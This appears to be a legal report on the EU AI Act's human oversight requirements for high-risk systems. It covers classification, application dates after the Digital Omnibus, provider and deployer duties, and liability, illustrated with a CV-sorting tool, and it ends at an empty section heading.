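# Human oversight under the EU AI Act and liability for systems that people cannot oversee

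## How the AI Act regulates high-risk systems, and when its rules apply

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Some systems, such as chatbots, are subject to transparency duties, and most AI is subject to few or no duties. The strictest rules short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use in the EU only if the systems meet detailed requirements. Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Some designs make this impossible, either because nobody can tell what the system is doing or because nobody can stop it in time. Whether the companies behind such a system face a fine,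 a damages claim or a prosecution depends on several bodies of law.

The Act works like product safety law. For decades the EU has regulated toys, lifts and medical devices by setting requirements for the product, making the manufacturer show before sale that the product meets them, and having national authorities police the market afterwards. Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk AI, which cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The check before sale is called the conformity assessment. In most fields the company checks its own system, though biometric systems can need assessment by an outside body. If the AI is part of a regulated product, the assessment follows that product's procedure, with the AI requirements added. Once the system is on sale, a market surveillance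 authority can investigate it and restrict, withdraw or recall it.

Requirements this general need technical standards to be usable. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. People designing for human oversight therefore have no harmonised standard on it yet.

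### Which systems are high-risk, and who answers for them

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or that is itself such a product, provided that the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives AI for robot-assisted surgery as an example. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters and credit scoring of individuals are both listed. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the annex names particular uses within each area, so operating in one of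 the areas does not by itself make a system high-risk.

In July 2026 the EU narrowed the AI Act's product route through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. Three of its changes affect how far Article 14 applies. First, a component that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Second, the Act no longer regulates machinery directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, so the maker of an AI-controlled factory robot will have to meet the oversight duty under that regulation instead of Article 14. Third, for the remaining Annex I products, the Commission may now limit individual requirements, including Article 14, where the product's own law already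 gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits, and until then a maker of medical devices cannot be sure that Article 14 will apply to its products in full.

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which means the use that the developer describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit how far a developer can avoid the high-risk category through the wording of these documents. If a company presents a general-purpose tool as fit for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding them in the terms of service does not help if the company's own examples promote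 them.

The Act divides responsibility between a provider and a deployer. For the CV sorter, the provider is the software company that develops it and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is a retailer that uses it to fill vacancies. The recruiter whom the retailer assigns to check the rankings is the overseer, this report's term for what the Act calls a natural person "to whom human oversight is assigned" (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The duties fall on the two companies. The software company must build a system that the recruiter can oversee, and the retailer must choose and equip the recruiter. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

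A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. The last case probably deserves the most attention, because it covers an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. That employer then has all the obligations of a provider, including those in Article 14. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. If it did, the employer is still responsible for making the system overseeable but cannot use this rule to get the information it needs to do so.

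### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class if the system does only minor work. Article 6(3) gives four grounds, and meeting any one of them is enough. The draft guidelines give examples of each, and the European Commission reads all four narrowly.

The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for. Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" does not count as such a task, because it involves a value judgement. The system may improve the result of a finished human activity, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report, but it may not put forward a substantially different answer. It may look for deviations in past decisions, as when a benefits office checks closed files for consistency, so long as it does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment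 without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as giving a caseworker the relevant legal provisions, but it may not recommend a result in the case.

Two further limits rule out most of the exemptions a provider might seek. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's reliability or performance at work. Scoring applicants from their CVs will normally count as profiling. A provider also can't gain an exemption by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses the combined configuration, including linked AI agents, as one system. The provider itself makes the first judgement on whether a system is exempt. It must document its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission had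 proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and Council refused.

Adding a person who signs off each decision does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. Bauer (2026), the head of a compliance consultancy, describes the rule more narrowly in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for failed oversight. The paper reports that a system stays in the class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output, which is correct but suggests that a reviewer who can overturn it would change the classification. The amount of human involvement can only help to show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that it only polishes finished human work. The Commission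 adds that a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring a human to take part.

A CV-sorting system stays high-risk even if an experienced recruiter reads every file and often disagrees with the system. The Act requires the provider to provide for human oversight because the system is high-risk, so the presence of that oversight does not change the classification.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue these guidelines, but it appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. It published a draft on 19 May and closed the consultation on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft covers only classification. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems,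 and those would be the place to look for its view of Article 14.

### When the rules apply

The Act takes effect in stages, and the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the stages that matter most here.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapters on governance, penalties and general-purpose AI models (fines for providers of those models came later) |
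| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, apart from those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
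| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for older AI components of the large EU information systems listed in Annex X |

The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. Parliament and the Council cited the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it decided that the standards were ready. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that both lawmakers rejected this and chose fixed dates. The rules will therefore start on those dates even if the standards are delayed again.

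Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the cut-off date. The Omnibus explains that this exemption covers a system's type and model, so if one unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off, every later unit of the same model is exempt too. A company that sells the first copy of its CV sorter in November 2027 can therefore keep selling new copies to private employers for years without complying with Article 14, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

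It is harder to say how long that protection lasts in practice, because AI products often change. The explanation in the Omnibus protects later units while the design "remains unchanged", but then makes full compliance depend on a "significant" change. Retraining a model on new data or replacing it with a newer one falls between the two, and the Omnibus offers no test for such changes. A new model that ranks people differently looks like a significant change to the design, while a routine security patch does not. Regulators and courts will have to decide the less clear cases.

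Published accounts also disagree about the dates in this rule. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still give the old cut-off, 2 August 2026, although they mention the postponement in the preceding paragraph. Cuatrecasas and Cooley, both writing after the final text appeared, tie the cut-off to the new application dates, which fits Parliament and Council's stated purpose for the change. Cooley also presents 2030 as the general deadline for any high-risk system intended for public authorities, whereas the Commission and the Future of Privacy Forum think tank's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) treat that date as part of Article 111(2). The 2030 date would then apply only to systems that were already on the market, and a benefits agency that buys a newly launched system in 2028 would get no extra time. This second reading seems better.

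This leaves a long gap in protection for people who suffer harm, because whether Article 14 applies can depend more on when a model first went on sale than on when the harm occurred. Suppose the CV sorter wrongly rejects an applicant in March 2027, and the recruiter had no way of seeing why. Nobody has breached Article 14, because it does not apply yet, so no regulator can impose a fine under it and a damages claim based on its breach fails. The same is true if the unchanged sorter rejects someone else in March 2028, because the first copy was on the market before December 2027. Only an applicant rejected by a newer or significantly redesigned system can rely on Article 14.

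The Act leaves data protection, consumer protection and product safety law in place, and the postponement did not change national rules on negligence, discrimination or crime. A lawyer might also argue that Article 14, published in 2024, shows what a careful developer should have been doing even before it became binding. This argument is reasonable under ordinary negligence rules but untested, because no court has yet applied Article 14.

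### Fines, damages and prosecution

A company whose system people cannot oversee can face three different proceedings. A regulator can impose an administrative fine, which goes to the public purse, even if no one was harmed. An injured person can sue for damages, but must usually prove the harm and its connection to the defendant. Criminal punishment requires a prosecutor and a conviction, and can fall on individual managers or engineers and, in many countries, on the company too. The AI Act provides only for administrative fines. It does not give an injured person a right to damages for a breach of Article 14, or make the breach a crime.

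National law can add criminal penalties and civil liability. Article 99(1) leaves member states to set the penalties for infringements, and the European Parliament and Council accept in the Omnibus that these may be criminal, although that passage concerns the newly banned practices, not high-risk systems. The Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to ease the problems of proof that AI creates for claimants in civil cases, but withdrew it in February 2025, as Bauer notes, and has not replaced it. Claimants must rely on national liability law and the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own law by 9 December 2026.

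## What Article 14 requires a provider to build

Article 14 describes what a person must be able to do with a high-risk system, but lets the provider choose most of the features that make this possible. Any more specific requirement is an interpretation of the text. The Digital Omnibus did not change the Article's five paragraphs, which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces in full.

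Suppose the retailer receives 400 applications for a store manager's job and runs them through the CV sorter. The software scores each applicant from 0 to 100, ranks them, proposes the top 20 for interview and drafts rejection emails for the rest. A recruiter then works through the list. A provider could comply with Article 14 using different features from those in this example.

### The duty and the risks it covers

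Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its "human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The duty therefore covers the recruiter's screen as well as the model that produces the scores, and tests before launch or a yearly audit are not enough to meet it. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers oversight during operation potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Giving the recruiter enough time and authority falls mainly under the retailer's duties as deployer.

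Article 14 does not define "effectively". The best guide is paragraph 2, under which oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For a hiring tool, the main risk is discrimination. If recruiters look at every ranking but could never notice or correct an unfair one, their oversight does not reduce that risk and is hard to call effective.

Paragraph 2 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". CEN and CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats the Act's definition of this as use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, and adds that it can be intentional or unintentional. So the software company can't design only for a diligent recruiter. Even if its instructions say to read every file, it should expect some recruiters to reject everyone below 50 points without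 opening their files. It should also expect some retailers to reuse old scores when deciding whom to promote.

### Built-in measures and measures left to the deployer

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", or it can identify measures that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out. In the CV sorter, a lock that holds back rejection emails until the recruiter releases them is a built-in measure, while the retailer would have to enforce a limit of 60 files per recruiter per day. The software company must work out both before it puts the product on the market, so it cannot leave the retailer to devise the oversight.

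The better reading is probably that a provider may rely on the deployer only for risks that design cannot reasonably remove, but this is unsettled. On that reading, the software company could not replace the email lock with a line in the manual asking recruiters to check rejections, because the lock is easy to build. Article 9, on risk management, supports this because it requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to use other controls for those they cannot eliminate. But paragraph 3 of Article 14 allows "either one or both" kinds of measure, which suggests that a provider may leave everything to the deployer even where it could have built in a safeguard. The words "when technically feasible" in paragraph 3 qualify only the built-in measures, and paragraph 1 has no such exception, which matters for designs that nobody can oversee.

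*Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's preamble, says the measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The email lock meets this description as long as the software cannot release the emails on its own. The recital also says it is essential, as appropriate, for systems to guide the overseer on whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

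### The five abilities in a recruitment tool

Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do. Point (a) covers understanding the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and monitoring it well enough to detect faults. The recruiter does not need to understand the model's mathematics, but when opening the vacancy they should see which kinds of jobs and languages the company tested the tool on, and for which applicants it is less reliable, such as people with long career breaks.

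Monitoring also requires live information. Suppose the tool fails to read scanned CVs and gives 35 applicants a score of 0. A recruiter who saw only the ranking would take them for the weakest candidates, but could spot the fault if the screen marked their files as unreadable and showed a warning that the number of unreadable files was unusually high. The warning must appear before the recruiter can release any rejections, and the recruiter must be able to enter the missing details or remove those files from the ranking.

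Point (b) deals with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider must only enable the overseer to "remain aware" of this tendency. On a narrow reading, a warning on the login page would be enough. But people can know about a bias and still have it, and paragraph 1 requires the oversight as a whole to be effective. A careful provider would therefore make it easier for recruiters to form their own view. It could hide the scores until the recruiter has assessed a sample of applicants, and avoid pre-ticking "reject". If a recruiter has accepted 300 proposals in a row at eight seconds each, the system could display a warning the same day, while the emails are still on hold.

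In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) also suggests a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes to test whether staff catch them. In the CV sorter, the mode might give third place for the manager's job to an applicant who has never managed anyone. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a planted mistake in live use could lead to a real one. The retailer would use it before launch and in training.

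Under point (c), the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools and methods available. A recruiter might read a score of 82 as an 82% chance of doing well in the job, when it measures how closely the CV matches the advert. The screen should therefore show what the score measures, how precise it is, and what counted for and against each applicant. If only two points separate the 20th applicant from the 45th and the tool's margin of error is five points, the recruiter needs to know that the cut-off for interviews is close to arbitrary.

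AESIA recommends explanations that go from the general to the specific, use language suited to the reader and include counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. The recruiter might read that one more year of managing staff would have moved an applicant from 48th place to 15th. If the applicant does have that year and the tool missed it, the recruiter should be able to correct the entry and get a new score within seconds. With 400 files to review, few recruiters will use an explanation that takes an hour to arrive. The explanation must also reflect the factors that determined the score, or it will mislead the recruiter.

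Point (d) covers deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, and disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. Article 14 does not define these words, but they call for different features:

- To do without the system, the recruiter needs to be able to open all 400 applications in order of arrival, with no scores.
- To disregard an output, the recruiter invites the applicant in 48th place and leaves the ranking as it is.
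- An override replaces the tool's decision with the recruiter's, and every later step has to follow the new decision. If the software recalculates the ranking overnight and discards the change, the recruiter has not overridden anything.
- A reversal undoes something that has already taken effect, for example by withdrawing a rejection and putting the applicant back in the running.

The first three should work immediately. How quickly reversal should work depends on how long the harm takes to become permanent. Reversal comes too late for an applicant who has accepted another job after being rejected, or whose interview slot has gone to someone else. Waiting two working days before sending any rejection would avoid many of these cases and cost the retailer little.

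Point (e) requires that the overseer be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The purpose of this is fairly clear for a surgical robot. A CV sorter does harm through the decisions it produces, so in a safe state it would stop scoring CVs and sending emails but keep every application, and the recruiter could go on working from an unranked list. The recruiter also needs a list of the applicants who have already received a decision based on the faulty scores.

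Stopping the software can itself cause harm. If the tool treats every unscored application as a rejection, or closes the vacancy at midnight whether or not anyone has read the files, pressing the stop button hurts the applicants it should protect. Queued emails have to stop within seconds, while the switch to manual work can take a few hours. The recruiter must also be able to stop the tool without phoning the software company, even if it runs on that company's servers. AESIA similarly calls for every system to have an immediate deactivation mechanism, along with a continuity plan that allows the work to resume.

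### The two-person check for biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces from a distance. The oversight measures must ensure that the deployer does not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium lawfully compared faces at the gate with a list of banned spectators, for example, a steward and a supervisor would each have to check a match before the stadium turned anyone away. Recital 73 allows the two people to come from one organisation or several, and one of them can be the system's operator. It also says that automatically logging their separate checks could be sufficient.

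The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It applies only where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law, so a police force cannot decide this for itself.

AESIA's guide could mislead providers about the scope of paragraph 5. The Act's definition of biometric identification covers comparison with the data of "individuals stored in a database" and sets no minimum size, so it includes checking people against a stadium's short list of banned spectators. The guide, however, limits biometric "identification" to a search through an entire population, calls comparison with a limited or preselected set of people "recognition", and notes that the Act refers to identification. A provider could therefore conclude that paragraph 5 does not apply to the stadium's list.

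### How much oversight is enough

Paragraph 5 does not apply to the CV sorter, so the Act sets no fixed number of reviewers for it. The software company's oversight measures need only be "commensurate" with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use, and the company has to enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

One version of the CV sorter might rank 30 applications for a recruiter who reads them all anyway, while another screens 5,000 and rejects 4,500 without anyone opening the files. Both are high-risk, but the second needs much more oversight because it is more autonomous and its mistakes affect more people, whose applications nobody will read. It is less clear whether "appropriate" allows a provider to leave out one of the five abilities. In a system that produces a single score on request, a separate stop button may add little if the user can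 already ignore the score. Someone refused a job could reply that the wording adjusts how much of each ability the provider owes, and that the legislator would have written "where necessary" if it had meant some to be optional. A provider whose tool affects people's livelihoods would be unwise to rely on the reading that lets it leave an ability out.

The provider has to work out how much oversight the system needs through the risk management process described on the European Commission's *Article 9* web page. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks, evaluates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. It repeats this throughout the system's life, using data collected once the system is on the market. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The provider must also consider how much knowledge,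 experience and training it can expect the deployer to have. For example, a hiring tool for small shop owners needs more on-screen guidance than one for trained personnel departments.

Suppose the software company set a limit before testing of 2 wrongful exclusions per 100 qualified applicants who have had a career break, and then finds that its tool excludes 12. It retrains the model and reduces the number to 5. It then adds a feature that flags these applicants' files for the recruiter before any rejection goes out. If recruiters in a trial catch 4 of the 5, the remaining risk is within the limit. If they catch only 1, the company cannot count the recruiter's review as a sufficient safeguard and has to improve the screen or the model, or narrow the product's purpose. Equality law applies separately, so staying within its own limit would not protect the company from a discrimination claim.

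This process is weak because the company chose the limit. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no figure. The draft standard from CEN and CENELEC would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptability, but the two bodies expressly leave the acceptable levels open. A market surveillance authority or a court can later disagree with the provider's judgement, but for now the provider has little to check that judgement against.

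Article 9 makes it hard to justify skipping the trial with recruiters. It requires testing to ensure that a system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including those of Article 14. The provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds the provider has defined in advance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares empirical testing with checklists. A checklist is simple to apply, but the paper warns that it may fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk, and that nobody could write a complete one because the possible requirements are endless, from the overseer's skills to the length of a shift. Checklists are still appearing, including the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). A checklist can confirm that the CV sorter has an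 override button, but only a trial shows whether recruiters use it when the ranking is wrong.

### Instructions and logs

An overseer needs the right information to use these abilities, and two other articles cover much of it. Article 13 imposes a transparency duty, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* explains as a response to the opacity and complexity of some AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* web page, a system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must come with instructions for use.

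Several things these instructions must contain directly support oversight. The software company must state how accurate the tool is and what could reduce that accuracy, and describe foreseeable circumstances that could put people's rights at risk. Where appropriate, it must report how the tool performs for particular groups, which is how the retailer would learn about the problem with career breaks. It must describe the oversight measures, including the technical aids for interpreting the output. Where applicable, it must also describe any ability the tool has to explain its results, though this requirement does not by itself oblige every system to have one.

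Article 13 covers the information the deployer receives, while Article 14(4) covers what the overseer can do. A 200-page manual on the personnel department's server might satisfy Article 13 and still leave the recruiter unaware that the tool misjudges career breaks. The provider should therefore put the limitations that matter for a decision on the screen where the recruiter makes it. For point (a), AESIA's guide only refers to its separate guide on transparency. That covers understanding the system's limits, but a document written before sale can't show the recruiter that the tool misread 35 CVs this morning.

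Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. RGPD's *Article 12*, a copy of the provision on a data protection training site, lists the purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. For the CV sorter, a useful log would link each score to the model version, the data the tool extracted from the CV, and the time. If applicants complain in May about rejections in March, the retailer can then find everyone affected by the same fault.

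It is less certain that the log must show what the recruiter did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on logging work that people and AI share, argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough for high-risk uses, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a breakdown in the oversight itself, which a log of system events does not capture. AESIA similarly wants the system to record both the action it proposed and the one the responsible person finally took. This seems right for the CV sorter, whatever Article 12 strictly requires, because without the recruiter's decisions neither company can tell whether the oversight works, and the software company has no data for updating its risk assessment.

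### AESIA's guide and the draft European standard

AESIA wrote its guide as part of Spain's pilot AI sandbox, a programme in which companies work with the authorities on complying with the Act. The guide is not binding and dates from December 2025, before the Omnibus. It is still one of the more detailed attempts by a regulator to turn Article 14 into product features.

AESIA's main recommendation is that high-risk uses should usually have a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves each action before it takes effect. It advises against relying on a "human on the loop", who can only reverse the system's actions afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to undo. In its example of a system that proposes welfare payments, an official examines the applications one by one.

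This goes further than Article 14, which does not require a person to approve every output. Approving each one is sensible for 400 job applications. With 5,000, it can become a routine click, and the retailer might oversee the system better by carefully reviewing a sample and all the borderline cases. AESIA also lets the deployer choose the autonomy level, with the provider supplying the mechanisms for each level. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 3, which requires the provider to identify, before sale, measures commensurate with the system's autonomy. The guide also expects people to be able to interpret the system's "reasoning mechanisms", whereas Article 14(4)(c) mentions only its output.

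The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, and it will carry more legal weight once the EU has cited it. DIN, the German standards body, sells the full text for about €105. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft's headings. They divide oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, and list four functions for the person in charge: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. Other headings cover the time available to react, overload, and limits on the risk that may remain when the provider leaves measures to the deployer. The table matches the guide and the draft's headings to Article 14 by subject.

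| Article 14 | Measures in AESIA's guide | Related headings in the draft, from DIN |
|---|---|---|
| (2) Risks | Risk management, including foreseeable misuse | Risk scenarios; reaction timeframe |
| (3) Type of measure | All the measures in the guide | Selection of measures; deployer-implemented measures |
| (4)(a) Understand and monitor | Transparency measures | Alert-triggered intervention; continuous monitoring |
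| (4)(b) Automation bias | Forced error mode; training | Awareness of automation bias; testing for it |
| (4)(c) Interpret | Suitable language; counterfactuals | Output interpretation support; training material |
| (4)(d) Override | Human in or on the loop | Disregard; override; reverse |
| (4)(e) Stop | Immediate deactivation | Safe state transition |
| (5) Biometric check | Procedure for two separate checks | Prevention of unreviewed outputs; reviewer independence |

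The headings show what the draft covers but not what it requires. Retrospective review has its own heading, although AESIA is wary of checks after the fact. A provider would need to read the clauses to learn when the draft allows such checks, or how quickly a hiring tool must respond to an override. The *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page from BSI, the British standards body, describes the standard as not specific to any sector, so the software company should expect to adapt some of it to recruitment itself.

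The draft is still some way from creating a presumption of conformity. BSI published its version on 30 July 2026, and DIN followed on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. No result of the enquiry appears to be public as of early December. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described a temporary shortcut for delayed AI standards that lets them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, publish the standard, and deal with the comments in the next version. If the shortcut covers this draft, the first published version may leave known objections unresolved. The EU would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal before it created a presumption of conformity. The first AI Act standard to be cited was the one on quality management, and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

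Older documents can refer to a draft that no longer covers human oversight. AESIA's guide cites prEN 18229-1, which was then to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. The current version of that draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging, and oversight has moved to Part 3. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, also offers guidance on human oversight, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025) page. Following it may help a provider design a better product, but it would give no presumption of conformity unless the EU cited a European version.

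## What the organisation using the system must do

The software company can give the recruiter a stop button, but only the retailer can authorise the recruiter to use it and allow enough time to notice when it is needed. Article 26 therefore gives the deployer, here the retailer, separate duties that start on the same dates as Article 14. Constantino argues in *Accountable AI* that the oversight requirements in the two articles bind both companies, because oversight fails if only one complies. That is true in practice, but each company is still responsible for its own duties.

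### The duties in Article 26

Under Article 26(1), the retailer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the CV sorter according to the instructions. If the instructions require recruiters to open every file before releasing a rejection, the retailer has to organise the work so that they can. The European Commission's *Article 26* web page gives the full text.

Paragraph 2 requires the retailer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these terms. A sensible reading is that the recruiter must know enough about hiring and about this tool to recognise a ranking that looks wrong. They must also be free to invite the applicant in 48th place, or stop the tool, without first persuading a manager. Support should include time, because training can't make up for a workload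 of 400 files in a four-hour afternoon, which leaves 36 seconds for each.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty concerning automation bias binds only providers, although deployers control many of the causes of that bias. For example, the retailer sets the workload and decides how managers react when a recruiter disagrees with the tool. The word "support" in Article 26 gives a regulator some basis for objecting to an impossible workload, but the article does not mention automation bias.

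Paragraph 3 leaves the retailer free to organise its own staff when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal newsletter In Principle, describes overseers of a pay-rise tool who check only that the overall results stay within a set level of parity. The retailer could add a check like this, but not as a replacement for file-by-file review if the instructions require that review. It should also decide in advance what would justify stopping its tool. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that deciding this in advance could be part of the deployer's duty under Article 26.

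The retailer must monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, paragraph 5 requires it to inform the software company or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and to suspend use. This requirement covers only risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. If the problem arises because recruiters ignore them, the retailer is probably in breach of paragraph 1 and has to correct its own practice.

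After a serious incident, the retailer must immediately tell the software company first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and infringements of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the tool led the retailer to reject women unlawfully because of maternity leave, the retailer would probably have to report it, even though nobody was physically hurt.

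Paragraph 6 requires the retailer to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months can be too short, since a rejection in March may lead to a claim in November. If the logs are on the software company's servers, the retailer should secure access to them in its contract. The retailer must also tell applicants it is using the tool on them. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

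### Staff training and the impact assessment

One training duty already applies, and it covers all AI systems. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty because the European Parliament and Council thought it did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had wanted to remove the direct duty on companies, but Parliament refused. The new wording, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur quotes in its *AI literacy* guidance, requires "measures to support the development of AI literacy", but companies need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

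The change does not lower the standard for people who oversee high-risk systems. A retailer that sends its recruiters on a general AI course may satisfy Article 4. But if the recruiters still read a score of 82 as an 82% chance of success, the retailer has not given them the competence that Article 26(2) requires. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written before the Omnibus, warns that just asking staff to read the instructions may not be enough. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping records of training, since a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

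Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. This duty would apply to a city council that used the same CV sorter as the retailer, though not to the retailer itself. The council would have to describe how it will carry out human oversight according to the instructions and what it will do if a risk occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It would also have to send the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority.

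Article 27 requires the council to describe its oversight but not to prove that the oversight works. A regulator could still compare the description with what the council does. For example, the council might have written that two officers would review each rejection, when one officer later cleared 300 rejections in a morning.

### When a deployer takes on the design duty

The retailer becomes the provider under Article 25 if it substantially modifies the CV sorter. A change is a substantial modification if the software company did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and the change either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the tool's intended purpose.

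Suppose the retailer's IT department disables the lock that holds back rejection emails. If the software company offered this as a setting and assessed the tool with the lock off, the retailer remains a deployer. If the IT staff bypassed the lock with their own code, they have probably affected compliance with Article 14, and the retailer now has all the duties of a provider. It needs a replacement for the lock and a new conformity assessment for the modified tool.

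The software company then stops being the provider of that modified system, but must still help the retailer comply. The exception for suppliers that ruled out high-risk use should not apply here, because the CV sorter was high-risk from the start.

Using the scores to decide promotions is harder to classify if the software company sold the tool only for recruitment. Article 25's rule on new purposes applies only to systems that were not already high-risk, so it does not cover the CV sorter. The rule on substantial modification requires "a change to an AI system", and the retailer has changed only what it does with the results. On this reading, the retailer remains a deployer that is breaking the instructions, and nobody has to design oversight for promotions. A court might want to treat the new use as a modification so that someone has that duty, but the definition makes this difficult.

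### Using a system that staff cannot interpret or stop

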